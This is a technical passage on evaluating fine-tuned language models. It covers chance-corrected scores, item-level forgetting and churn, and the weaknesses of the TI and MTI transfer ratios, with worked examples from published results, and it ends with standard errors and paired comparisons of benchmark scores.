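$$s_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{ks-1}{k-1}$$

Correcting for chance multiplies a point change by $k/(k-1)$, which makes tests with different numbers of options easier to compare. The share of errors removed stays the same, because the correction multiplies the gain and the base model's error rate by the same factor. Relative gain, however, can change a lot. On a four-option test, a rise from 30% to 40% is a relative gain of 33% before correction and 200% after it, since the corrected scores are 6.7% and 20%. If the base score is 26%, a ten-point rise becomes a corrected relative gain of 1,000%. After correction, relative gain is therefore misleading when the base score is near the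 level of guessing, rather than near zero.

On a four-option test, the rise from 20% to 25% becomes a rise from −6.7% to 0% once the scores are corrected for guessing. The five-point gain may come only from better answer formatting.

### A Swahili gain that is both smaller and larger than the English one

The disagreement between formulas can be much bigger in practice. Yang and colleagues tested the raw Qwen2.5-7B and its RL-trained successor, Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, on the English MATH500 and on its Swahili translation:

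| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Score, before → after | 50.6% → 77.6% | 2.4% → 24.2% |
| Right answers out of 500 | 253 → 388 | 12 → 121 |
| Point change | +27.0 | +21.8 |
| Relative gain | 53% | 908% |
| Remaining errors removed | 55% | 22% |
| Change in log-odds | 1.22 | 2.56 |

Swahili gained fewer points than English, but its relative gain was about seventeen times as large. Both comparisons are correct, but reporting the 908% relative gain without the scores would be misleading. The fine-tuned model still fails three-quarters of the Swahili problems, and the percentage is so high mainly because the base model solved only 12 of them.

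In Telugu, the score rose from 4.4% to 25.8%, a gain of 21.4 points, which is almost the same as in Swahili. But the relative gain was 486%, about half the Swahili figure, because the base model happened to solve 22 problems in Telugu and 12 in Swahili. A difference of ten problems in the base model's results nearly doubled the relative gain.

The prompt also affects these measures. When given no template instead of Qwen's instruction template, the base model solved only one of 500 Swahili problems. Using that score as the baseline raises the point change only to 24.0 but the relative gain to 12,000%.

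On very hard tests, relative gain can depend on a single correct answer. For the AIME exams, Yang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems, so each score is out of 480. On the 2024 exam in Bengali, the base model got one answer right and the RL-trained model got 18. That is a relative gain of 1,700% but only 3.5 percentage points, and the 17 extra correct answers could all come from two problems. For the 1.5B model in the same series, they entered "None" on both AIME exams because its base model scored zero in most languages.

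It seems best to use the change in points as the default measure, and to publish both raw scores and the number of questions so that readers can work out the other measures. Where relative gain is needed, evaluators can decide in advance how many questions the base model must answer correctly for a test to be included.

### Counting the questions gained and lost

All the formulas so far start from two averages. With the individual answers, it is possible to see which questions changed. Harmon and colleagues sort every question into one of four outcomes:

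| | Right after fine-tuning | Wrong after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Retention | Forgetting |
| **Wrong before** | Backward transfer | Non-acquisition |

Let $a_i^{\text{pre}}$ be 1 if the base model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $a_i^{\text{post}}$ be the same for the fine-tuned model. For a test of $N$ questions, item-level forgetting and item-level backward transfer are

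$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0\}$$

$$BT=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the sums count questions. The name $BT$ is a little misleading because Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's backward transfer is a net change in accuracy and can be negative, whereas $BT$ here counts only gains.

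The two quantities fit together with the point change in a simple way. The base model's score is the retained share plus $F$, and the fine-tuned model's score is the retained share plus $BT$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$t-b = BT-F$$

The averages therefore determine the difference between $BT$ and $F$, but not the size of either. $F$ is at least $b-t$ and at most the smaller of $b$ and $1-t$. If both models score 60%, $F$ could be anything from 0% to 40%, but conventional measures of forgetting would be zero because they use only the drop in the average.

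This kind of scoring requires a test that marks each answer right or wrong. Translation quality and other graded scores need a different treatment.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Guessing adds a lot to raw $F$ and $BT$ on multiple-choice tests. Suppose two models guess independently at random on a test with two options per question. Each scores about 50%, and on about a quarter of the questions the first model is right and the second is wrong. The raw formula would count that as 25% forgetting, although nothing was forgotten.

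Harmon and colleagues correct for this with a simple model of guessing: on each question, the model either knows the answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses, there should then be one lucky one. Since a share $1-b$ of the base model's answers is wrong, the share it got right by luck is $(1-b)/(k-1)$. To estimate how much forgetting comes from chance, they multiply this by the share of answers that the fine-tuned model gets wrong:

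$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-b}{k-1}\,(1-t)$$

The chance part of backward transfer is the share that the base model got wrong, multiplied by the share that the fine-tuned model got right by luck:

$$BT_{\text{chance}}=(1-b)\,\frac{1-t}{k-1}$$

These two expressions are equal. The adjusted scores subtract them and replace any negative result with zero:

$$F_{\text{true}}=\max(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

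$$BT_{\text{true}}=\max(BT-BT_{\text{chance}},\,0)$$

Because the same amount comes off both, the adjustment leaves the net change as it was, unless one of the results hits zero.

Harmon and colleagues illustrate the formula with a four-option test on which accuracy drops from 80% to 70%. They put raw forgetting at 10% and chance-adjusted forgetting at "only about 6%". The raw figure assumes that the fine-tuned model gained no questions. With that assumption, the arithmetic is

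$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-0.8}{4-1}\times(1-0.7)=0.0667\times0.3=0.02$$

$$F_{\text{true}}=0.10-0.02=0.08$$

The stated formula gives 8%. Dropping the assumption doesn't give 6% either, because raw forgetting must be at least 10% when accuracy falls by ten points, and any gains elsewhere would push it higher. The 6% figure appears in both Harmon and colleagues' October 2025 preprint and the 2026 ICLR conference version. It is only an illustration, so the error need not affect the paper's results, but it will confuse anyone who checks their own code against it.

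They also report ceilings, since a model can't forget what it never knew. The most that a model could forget is the base model's chance-corrected score, and the most that it could have gained is the fine-tuned model's:

$$F_{\max}=\max\left(\frac{kb-1}{k-1},\,0\right)$$

$$BT_{\max}=\max\left(\frac{kt-1}{k-1},\,0\right)$$

In the example, forgetting can be at most 73.3% and backward transfer at most 60%, so the model lost 8 of the 73.3 points it could have lost.

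The correction assumes that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer, and that its guesses before and after fine-tuning are independent. Because the formula multiplies averages, the independence assumption is stronger than it sounds. Suppose a model knows half the answers on a four-option test and guesses the rest afresh each time, and fine-tuning changes nothing. It scores 62.5% both times. It guesses right the first time and wrong the second on $0.5\times0.25\times0.75=9.4\%$ of the questions, but the formula subtracts only $0.375\times0.375/3=4.7\%$. The remaining 4.7% would count as forgetting, with an equal amount of backward transfer. The subtraction is too small because the formula ignores that questions the model had to guess are more likely than the others to come out wrong the second time.

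Real models also depart from random guessing in a way that has the opposite effect. A model that can't answer a question may pick the same wrong option every time, which produces fewer chance flips than the formula predicts. INTELLECT-2, a 32B model that Harmon and colleagues believe was barely changed by its RL training, showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer, which suggests that the error left after adjusting for chance can be small. As a further check, they counted changes only on questions where two runs of the base model agreed and two runs of the trained model agreed. Across the individual tests, this stricter count correlated strongly with the chance-adjusted one. Repeating the runs takes more compute, but it removes unstable answers without assuming anything about how models guess.

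Both methods also count an answer as forgotten when the fine-tuned model still knows it but no longer gives it in the expected form, so neither can show that knowledge has gone from the weights.

### How equal averages hide large changes

Harmon and colleagues compared Meta's base Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version, and their results show how much an average can hide. The figures below are percentages adjusted for chance, and the last column uses the ceilings as an estimate of each model's knowledge.

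| Category | Lost | Gained | Known, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 | 3.9 | 79.1 → 46.2 |
| Liberal arts | 7.6 | 9.8 | 64.6 → 67.5 |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 7.3 | 19.3 | 30.5 → 46.9 |
| Mathematics, free answers | 1.6 | 11.8 | 3.7 → 14.0 |
| All categories | 10.8 | 11.4 | 54.5 → 55.1 |

The overall score rose by 0.6 points, which most people would read as no change. But 10.8% of the model's answers changed from right to wrong and 11.4% from wrong to right. The category averages show some of this, with a large loss in culture offsetting gains in mathematics, but they also hide losses. The liberal arts average rose by 2.9 points even though 7.6% of the answers in that category changed from right to wrong.

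Small losses are easier to interpret when compared with their ceilings. The raw model could solve only 3.7% of the free-answer mathematics problems, so the 1.6% lost after instruction tuning is over 40% of what it could solve. In liberal arts, the loss of 7.6% is about an eighth of what the raw model answered correctly.

The culture result needs some caution because the category contains just two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations. Some of the 25.3% may also come from a difference in prompting, since only the raw model saw worked examples in its prompt.

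*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, a 2026 paper on prompt editing, uses the word churn for the number of questions whose answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which is $F+BT$ in the notation here. The net change is $BT-F$. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) measured both in 1,707 single-task comparisons between a model and a compressed copy of it. The median churn was 12% of the questions, while the median net change was 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two accuracies were identical, but in half of those the churn was at least 7.2%. In the most extreme of them, 34 of 198 questions went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right.

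These figures show that an unchanged score is weak evidence of an unchanged model. They don't show how much churn to expect from fine-tuning, because compression stores a model's weights less precisely and isn't meant to teach it anything.

The close balance between gains and losses may seem surprising. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which introduced the term "flips" for such changes in compressed models, points out that on a four-option test any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right. At 60% accuracy, wrong answers would have to change 4.5 times as often as right ones for gains and losses to balance. That is plausible if models are less sure of their wrong answers, so that a small disturbance can change them.

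Some churn comes from the randomness of sampled answers (see "Telling a real loss from noise"), but much of it remains when each question is asked repeatedly. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compared successive versions of models with 7–8 billion parameters and found reliable changes on 21% of the questions after a minor update to Llama and on 28% after a new generation of Qwen. Asking each question only once missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed. Among commercial models, *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) found reliable changes on 12–24% of the questions between versions. When the version labels were shuffled at random 1,000 times, the same criteria almost never flagged any question. A new version usually involves much more than one round of fine-tuning, so a light fine-tune may well change less.

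Churn matters when the questions on a test aren't interchangeable. If a test consists of similar sums, a model that starts getting some wrong and as many others right is about as useful as before. Harmon and colleagues argue that knowledge is different, because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. Gains elsewhere also don't make up for losses when a company has built a product around particular questions its model used to answer correctly.

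To measure any of this, evaluators need both models' marked answers to exactly the same questions. Publications rarely include these. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and none came with question-by-question results for the tasks in the claim. Readers who have only the two average scores can still work out the minimum amount of forgetting, which is $b-t$ if the score fell and zero if it didn't.

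## Dividing the gain elsewhere by the gain on the trained task

Ranking models by how little they lose on held-out tests would reward very light fine-tuning. A model trained for only one step would rank near the top because it had hardly changed, but it would have learned almost nothing. Two indices from 2025 account for this by dividing the gain on held-out tests by the gain on the trained task. Huan and colleagues proposed the Transferability Index (TI) in July to measure transfer between tasks, and Yang and colleagues adapted it to languages in October as the Multilingual Transferability Index (MTI).

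### How to calculate TI and MTI

Huan and colleagues sort twelve benchmarks into three groups of four: mathematics, other reasoning (science, coding, planning and healthcare exams) and non-reasoning (such as following instructions and answering questions about a passage). The first step is to average the relative gains within each group. With $b_i$ and $t_i$ as the scores on benchmark $i$ before and after fine-tuning, the average for a group $g$ of $n_g$ benchmarks is

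$$G_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\frac{t_i-b_i}{b_i}$$

The second step is to divide the held-out group's average by the average for mathematics, the trained domain:

$$\text{TI}_g=100\times\frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

These are the figures for the copy of Qwen3-14B-Base that Huan and colleagues trained with RL on mathematics:

| Group | Benchmark | Before → after (%) | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
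| Mathematics | AIME 2024 | 13.0 → 55.7 | +328% |
| Mathematics | AIME 2025 | 9.3 → 38.0 | +309% |
| Mathematics | MATH500 | 60.4 → 87.8 | +45% |
| Mathematics | OlympiadBench | 27.9 → 33.8 | +21% |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA | 10.0 → 28.2 | +182% |
| Non-reasoning | MC-TACO | 67.7 → 74.0 | +9% |
| Non-reasoning | IFEval | 69.2 → 70.0 | +1% |
| Non-reasoning | HaluEval | 35.7 → 40.7 | +14% |

The average relative gain is 175.9% in mathematics and 51.6% on the non-reasoning tests, so the TI for non-reasoning is 29.3. Huan and colleagues count any TI above zero as positive transfer. (A few benchmarks with low base scores supply most of both averages, a problem that "Averaging over benchmarks" takes up.)

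MTI works on one benchmark at a time. Let $r_{i,l}$ be the relative gain on benchmark $i$ in language $l$, and let $L$ be the set of training languages. For a language outside that set,

$$\text{MTI}_{i,l}=\frac{r_{i,l}}{\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{m\in L}r_{i,m}}$$

When all the training data is in English, the denominator is the relative gain in English. MTI is a ratio and TI is a percentage, so an MTI of 1 corresponds to a TI of 100. In the previous section's example, the relative gain in Swahili is about seventeen times the relative gain in English, which gives an MTI of 17.02.

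The RL run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gives more ordinary values. Its relative gain on MATH500 was 5.9% in English. The Japanese score rose from 52.4% to 58.6%, a relative gain of 11.8%, so the MTI for Japanese is 2.0. The Chinese score rose only from 53.0% to 53.4%, which gives an MTI of 0.13. The average MTI over all ten untrained languages is 1.16. Yang and colleagues average a language's MTIs across several benchmarks to get one score for that language.

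TI averages the gains across benchmarks before dividing, while MTI divides on each benchmark and then averages the ratios. Suppose that on one benchmark English gains 1% and Swahili loses 10%, and on another both gain 50%. TI is then 20% divided by 25.5%, or 0.78, while MTI is the average of −10 and 1, or −4.5. A single benchmark on which English barely improved can therefore dominate MTI.

Both indices are meant to show how much of the trained gain carries over, which can be useful. Suppose one training recipe raises mathematics scores by 20% and lowers held-out scores by 5%, and another raises mathematics scores by 40% and lowers held-out scores by 8%. The second does more damage overall but less per unit of mathematics gained. A team that plans to train until it reaches a fixed mathematics score might reasonably prefer the second recipe. Dividing by the trained gain also lets a team compare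 runs of different lengths or from different base models, which would otherwise have little in common.

### When the model has learned little

The ratio is misleading as a measure of how much a model lost. The averages below are calculated from the benchmark scores in the July 2025 preprint by Huan and colleagues. The first two models are copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, trained by SFT on worked solutions from a larger model, which had its "thinking" mode off for one copy and on for the other.

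| Model | Mathematics, average relative gain | Non-reasoning, average relative gain | TI, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, SFT without thinking | +18% | −45% | −250.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, SFT with thinking | +157% | −65% | −41.2 |
| s1.1-7B | +33% | −55% | −166.3 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | +183% | −63% | −34.6 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | +255% | −71% | −28.0 |
| LIMO-32B | +116% | −8% | −6.7 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | +385% | −32% | −6.8 |

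The model trained with thinking lost more than the one trained without it, but its TI is much closer to zero because it gained almost nine times as much in mathematics. Of the next three models, which all started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OpenThinker3-7B lost the most but has the best TI, while s1.1-7B lost the least but has the worst.

After SFT without thinking, the model had lost 45% on the non-reasoning tests and gained only 18% in mathematics. A value of −250 is a fair description of that poor trade-off, but it is a poor guide to what would happen with more training. If the loss kept growing at the same rate until the mathematics gain also reached 157%, the loss would be 393%, which is impossible because no score can fall by more than 100%.

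A large enough gain in mathematics also makes any loss look small, because relative losses stop at 100% while relative gains have no upper limit when the base score is low. DAPO-Qwen-32B gained 385%, so even if it had scored zero on every non-reasoning test, its TI would have been only −26, compared with −166 for s1.1-7B.

For example, LIMO-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B have almost identical TIs, but DAPO-Qwen-32B lost far more on some non-reasoning tests. LIMO-32B's largest relative loss on such a test was 16%, on CoQA, where it fell from 9.4% to 7.9%. DAPO-Qwen-32B fell from 83.8% to 59.8% on IFEval and from 52.1% to 25.5% on HaluEval. Someone who needs a model that follows instructions would want to know about DAPO-Qwen-32B's losses, but couldn't detect them from the TI.

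A small denominator inflates gains in the same way. For other reasoning, the copy trained with SFT without thinking has a TI of 741.5, while the RL copy of the same base model has a TI of around 80. But the RL copy gained more in both other reasoning (148% against 134%) and mathematics (176% against 18%). The SFT copy has the higher index only because its gain in mathematics was so small.

### When the trained gain is close to zero

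With a denominator near zero, the ratio can take almost any value. On MATH500, s1.1-7B scored 75.8% in English, up from 74.8% for its base model, which is five more right answers out of 500. The relative gain is 1.3%, and Yang and colleagues divide every other language's gain by it:

| Language | Before → after (%) | Change (points) | MTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 49.8 → 57.4 | +7.6 | 11.41 |
| French | 62.6 → 69.6 | +7.0 | 8.36 |
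| Swahili | 18.0 → 16.4 | −1.6 | −6.65 |
| Telugu | 26.6 → 20.4 | −6.2 | −17.43 |

OpenThinker3-7B, which has the same base model, fell 16.2 points in Telugu, to 10.4%. Its Telugu MTI is −4.14, less negative than the other model's −17.43, because it gained 11 points in English.

The average MTI of s1.1-7B over the ten languages is 0.31, but no language has an MTI near that value. The closest are −0.87 for Spanish and 1.51 for Russian. The average is small because the positive values, which add up to about 30, nearly cancel the negative ones, which add up to about −27. It therefore doesn't show that about a third of the English gain carried over to a typical language.

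If the model had answered five fewer English questions correctly, its English gain would be zero and every MTI would be undefined. With six fewer, the English gain would become a tiny loss, and Telugu's MTI would jump to about +87 and Thai's would drop to about −57, even though the model's Telugu and Thai results were unchanged. Chance can easily produce a difference of six questions out of 500 (see "Telling a real loss from noise").

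An older ratio from AI safety research has the same weakness. Burns and colleagues introduced "performance gap recovered" in 2023, when they studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Let $w$ be the weak model's score, $s$ the score of the strong model trained on the weak model's labels, and $c$ the score of the strong model trained on correct labels. Then

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{s-w}{c-w}$$

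If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 70% when trained on weak labels and 80% when trained on correct ones, the strong model has recovered half of the gap, a PGR of 50%. If the weak model instead scores 79%, the gap is one point, so a strong model that scores 78% with weak labels has a PGR of −100%, and one that scores 81% has a PGR of 200%. Dividing by a small difference makes the result unstable, whether the difference is a gap between two models, as it is here, or a gain from fine-tuning.

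### When the score on the trained task falls

Fine-tuning can also lower the score in the training language, which makes the denominator negative. The sign of the ratio then no longer shows whether the held-out score rose or fell:

| Trained task or language | Held-out test | Ratio | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | Positive | Positive transfer |
| Rose | Fell | Negative | Negative transfer |
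| Fell | Rose | Negative | Held-out improvement despite a loss in training |
| Fell | Fell | Positive | Both got worse |

In the TI results of Huan and colleagues, the mathematics average rose for every model, so the denominators are all positive. MTI's denominators are not always positive because it treats each benchmark separately, including benchmarks far from the training data. For example, the models were trained in English, but the science questions in GPQA-Diamond are very different from the mathematics problems they were trained on.

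On GPQA-Diamond, for example, OpenThinker3-7B's English score fell from 36.36% to 23.23%, and its average over all eleven languages fell from 29.71% to 16.02%. Its MTI is +1.318. Yang and colleagues interpret a positive MTI as successful transfer, and a value above 1 as a larger gain in the new language than in the training language. Here, a value above 1 means that the other languages lost proportionally more than English did.

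The mistake also affects the overall scores. OpenThinker2-7B has MTIs of 0.093, 0.876 and 1.843 on the three mathematics tests, which average 0.94. On GPQA-Diamond, its MTI is 1.604, even though its accuracy over the eleven languages fell from 29.71% to 20.02%. Including that test raises the overall MTI to 1.10, which moves the model across the line that is supposed to separate partial transfer from more-than-full transfer.

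The RL run on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shows the opposite reversal. On GPQA-Diamond, English fell by 3.54 points, while French had the biggest gain of any language (7.07 points) and Swahili the biggest loss (also 7.07). Dividing by the negative English gain gives French an MTI of about −2.1 and Swahili one of about +2.9, so ranking by MTI would put Swahili first and French last.

A more careful rule would be to calculate the ratio only when the trained score rose. But leaving the other runs out of the report would bias the results by hiding runs that damaged the trained language. It is better to keep every run in the table with both changes in points, and leave the ratio blank where the trained score did not rise.

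### Zero base scores and values that do not add up

A base score of zero makes relative gain undefined, so it can also remove a language from an average MTI. The raw Qwen2.5-7B got no answers right on the 2025 AIME in Thai, Swahili or Telugu. Its RL-trained successor has an MTI of 1.217 on that exam, which matches the average of the other seven languages. Thai is left out of that average even though the successor scored 3.13% in it, a gain almost as large as the 3.75 points in English.

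On the 2024 exam, the base model scored zero in Swahili and Telugu, and the MTI of 3.189 matches the average of the other eight languages. Bengali accounts for 39% of the total because the base model happened to get a single Bengali answer right. If it had got none right, Bengali would have dropped out too, and the average of the remaining seven would have been about 2.2. The MTI may therefore cover fewer languages for a weak base model than for a strong one, and the missing languages tend to be those where the base model was weakest.

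TI has the same difficulty with whole benchmarks. Huan and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored zero on both AIME exams before RL, and 0.3% on one and zero on the other afterwards. The average relative gain in mathematics is strictly undefined, because the baseline scores on these exams are zero. The published TI of 93.7 for other reasoning follows only if the average leaves out both exams and covers just MATH500 and OlympiadBench. Counting the exams as no gain would be just as easy to justify, and would halve the denominator and give a TI of about 187.

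On the non-reasoning tests, the same model rose from 0.3% to 1.3% on CoQA and from 1.1% to 2.1% on HaluEval, and fell slightly on the other two. Yet its TI for non-reasoning is 104.5, which could be misread as meaning that its non-reasoning skills improved as much as its mathematics.

Because so many steps separate a TI from the scores behind it, mistakes are also hard to spot. Huan and colleagues list TI values for 15 models, 30 values in all. With the undefined exams left out, 23 of the 30 follow from their benchmark scores to within half a point. The other seven don't, and three of them are far off:

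| Model | Group | Published TI | TI from the published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-14B (RL) | Non-reasoning | +38.9 | −6.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct-2501-Reasoning | Non-reasoning | −128.0 | −18.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B-SimpleRL | Other reasoning | +88.5 | about +1,860 |

The first row matters most, because the sign changes. General-Reasoner rose by 20 points on HaluEval and by 2.8 on IFEval, but it fell from 10.0% to 4.8% on CoQA and from 67.7% to 51.2% on MC-TACO, which together make a small average loss. In the Llama row, nearly all of the recomputed value comes from a rise on ACPBench from 0.3% to 15.4%, and the 0.3% may well be a misprint. The tables alone don't show whether the error in each case is in the index or in a score.

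The controlled study has a smaller discrepancy. It reports a TI for other reasoning of 68.6 for SFT with thinking and 79.6 for RL. The 68.6 is also the SFT model's ACPBench score in the same row of the table, so it could be a copying error. Recalculating the TI from the published scores gives 85.7 for SFT and 83.9 for RL, which reverses their order. RL then has the lower index even though it gained more in both mathematics and other reasoning, but the difference is too small to mean much.

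None of this affects the raw scores, and the large falls after SFT are plain from those without any index.

### Reporting the two gains separately

The simplest alternative is to report the gain on the trained task and the gain elsewhere as two numbers. A graph with the first on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis makes many models easy to compare. Each model is a point, and its TI or MTI is the slope of the line from the origin to that point.

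The failures are easy to see on this graph. LIMO-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B lie on nearly the same line through the origin, but DAPO-Qwen-32B is much further from the origin. Close to the vertical axis, where s1.1-7B sits on MATH500, a small sideways shift changes the slope enormously. A model that got worse at everything, at the lower left, can have the same slope as a model that got better at everything, at the upper right.

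A single figure for this trade-off is sometimes still useful, and it is clearer to state it as the number of points lost elsewhere for each point gained on the trained task. SFT with thinking raised the mathematics average by 22.1 points and lowered the non-reasoning average by 24.5, a loss of about 1.1 points per point gained. SFT without thinking raised mathematics by only 4.6 points and lowered non-reasoning by 16.6, a loss of about 3.6 points per point gained. The order is the same as with TI, but the second figure is about three times the first rather than six times. It seems sensible to report such a figure only when the trained gain is clearly larger than the noise in it, and always alongside the two changes.

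Another option is to divide by something that can't change sign. The generalization score of Huang and colleagues is the share of remaining errors removed, averaged over all the test languages. Its denominator is the base model's error rate, which is positive for any model short of a perfect score. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base on English mathematics data and tested it on GPQA-Diamond in three languages:

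| | English | Chinese | German | Generalization score | Ratio of relative gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 21.1% | 20.0% | 20.7% | 0.0 | |
| After SFT | 12.5% | 5.1% | 11.7% | −13.7 | +1.4 |
| After RL | 30.0% | 23.5% | 25.2% | +7.0 | +0.5 |

The last column applies the MTI formula, with Chinese and German as the untrained languages. According to MTI, the model that got worse in every language transferred three times as well as the one that improved in every language. The generalization score has the correct signs, but it can't replace MTI because it includes the training language in the average and doesn't show how much of the English gain reached the other languages.

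An older study suggests a way to keep the idea behind the ratio without dividing. In *Measuring Cross-Lingual Transferability of Multilingual Transformers on Sentence Classification*, Chi, Huang and Mao (2023) compared models only at points where the models had learned the task equally well. They fine-tuned each model in one language with various random settings, saved checkpoints along the way, and kept those whose error on the training examples was just above a chosen level. For each of these checkpoints, they measured how much higher the error was on human translations of the same examples. Their score, IGAP, is the smallest such difference.

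On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, IGAP usually ranked three models in the same order across six language pairs, while the plain difference between validation scores in the two languages ranked them inconsistently. IGAP also rose steadily as training error fell, so the better a model had learned the task in one language, the more performance it tended to lose in the other. This is further evidence against treating transfer as a fixed rate per unit learned, as TI and MTI do.

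Chi and colleagues worked with sentence classifiers that mostly couldn't do the task before fine-tuning, so their measure doesn't include a base score. But the same matching would work for language models that start with some ability. In the Qwen3-14B comparison, the copy trained by SFT without thinking finished at 77.2% on MATH500 and the RL copy at 87.8%. If the RL run had saved a checkpoint at about 77%, evaluators could directly compare the held-out scores of two models with similar mathematical ability. This takes extra storage and testing, and it fails if one run never reaches the other's level.

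## Telling a real loss from noise

A model can score a few points higher or lower when a test is repeated, even without further training. Before interpreting a change in score, evaluators need to know how large a change chance alone could produce.

### Where the variation comes from

Part of the noise comes from the choice of questions. A benchmark's 500 problems are a sample of all the similar problems its makers could have written, and another 500 would give a slightly different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) starts from this idea and applies the standard formulas of experimental science to language-model tests, which had rarely come with error bars.

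The model's answers also vary, because each one is a random sample. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this variation "prediction noise" and calls the variation from the choice of questions "data noise". The total variance is the sum of the two variances. Asking each question many times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

Evaluation software also adds variation. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran the same 8B Llama model twice with the same command and random sampling switched off. Even so, 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or the serving software changed 2.4–2.8% of them. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding in a different order can change which word the model picks. These changes nearly cancelled out over all 25,282 questions,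 moving accuracy by at most 0.14 points, but accuracy on one of the smaller tasks moved by 0.53 points.

The training seed sets the random choices made during fine-tuning, such as the order of the examples. Wang compared models that differed only in their seeds. Statistically significant differences between them appeared more often than chance would predict on one benchmark, and less often on another. Testing a single fine-tuned model repeatedly can't measure this variation. A claim about one released model doesn't need to account for it, but a claim that a training method harms performance in Swahili needs several training runs. Suppose three runs change the Swahili score by −4, −1 and +2 points. The average is −1, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval extends about 7.5 points either side of it.

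### The standard error of one score

The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from the value it would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a score $p$ on $N$ independent questions, with one answer to each, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

A score of 75% on 500 questions has a standard error of 1.9 points. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 71% to 79%.

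On a 30-question AIME exam, each question is worth 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model ten times on the 2024 exam. It averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. For one run, the binomial formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points. Since variances add, the choice of questions accounts for about $\sqrt{8.3^2-4.8^2}=6.7$ points. Averaging ten runs reduces the error from run-to-run variation from 4.8 to 1.5 points but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions.

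An earlier section mentioned that the gains of RL models built on this one fell within the range of its scores from run to run. That range is too strict a standard for an average of ten runs, which varies much less than a single run. DeepScaleR averaged 37.0%, a gain of 8.3 points. The standard error of that gain, estimated from the spread of both models' runs, is about 2.6 points, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. DeepScaleR also gained 8.0 points on the 2025 exam, and Hochlehnert and colleagues single it out as the exception among these models.

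STILL-3, another RL model with the same base, gained 6.0 points on the 2024 exam, or 2.6 standard errors by the same calculation. On the 2025 exam it gained only 1.7 points, which is well within the noise. Ten runs are good evidence of a gain on those thirty 2024 problems, but weak evidence of a gain on any others. Hochlehnert and colleagues sensibly recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, but adding questions would give better evidence about other problems, which adding runs can't do.

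The usual formula is unreliable for small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. In the multilingual AIME results of Yang and colleagues, a base score of 0.21% is one correct answer out of 480. With $N=480$, the formula gives an interval that starts below zero. The interval is also too narrow, because the 480 answers are 16 attempts at each of 30 problems.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse on smaller tests. They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula for proportions, or a simple Bayesian one. If a model gets none of 30 questions right in a single attempt, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval extends to 11%. The bootstrap, which estimates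 uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the test's questions at random, also gives a standard error of zero, because every redraw contains only wrong answers.

### Comparing the models question by question

When two models are tested on the same questions, hard questions tend to be hard for both. Subtracting one model's result from the other's on each question cancels much of that shared difficulty, so the change in score is less noisy than you would estimate from the two models' separate standard errors.

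Score each question −1 if the fine-tuned model lost it, +1 if it gained it and 0 if nothing changed. With $n_-$ questions lost and $n_+$ gained, the average of these numbers is the change in score, $d=(n_+-n_-)/N$. Their squares are 1 for every changed question and 0 for the rest, so the average square is $(n_++n_-)/N$. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

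$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{n_++n_-}{N}-d^2\right)}$$

Here is an invented 500-question test:

| | Right after fine-tuning | Wrong after fine-tuning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 340 | 35 | 375 |
| **Wrong before** | 15 | 110 | 125 |
| **Total** | 355 | 145 | 500 |

The score fell from 75% to 71%. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.8 points for the change and an interval from −9.5 to +1.5, which includes zero. A paired analysis gives a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval from −6.7 to −1.3, which excludes zero.

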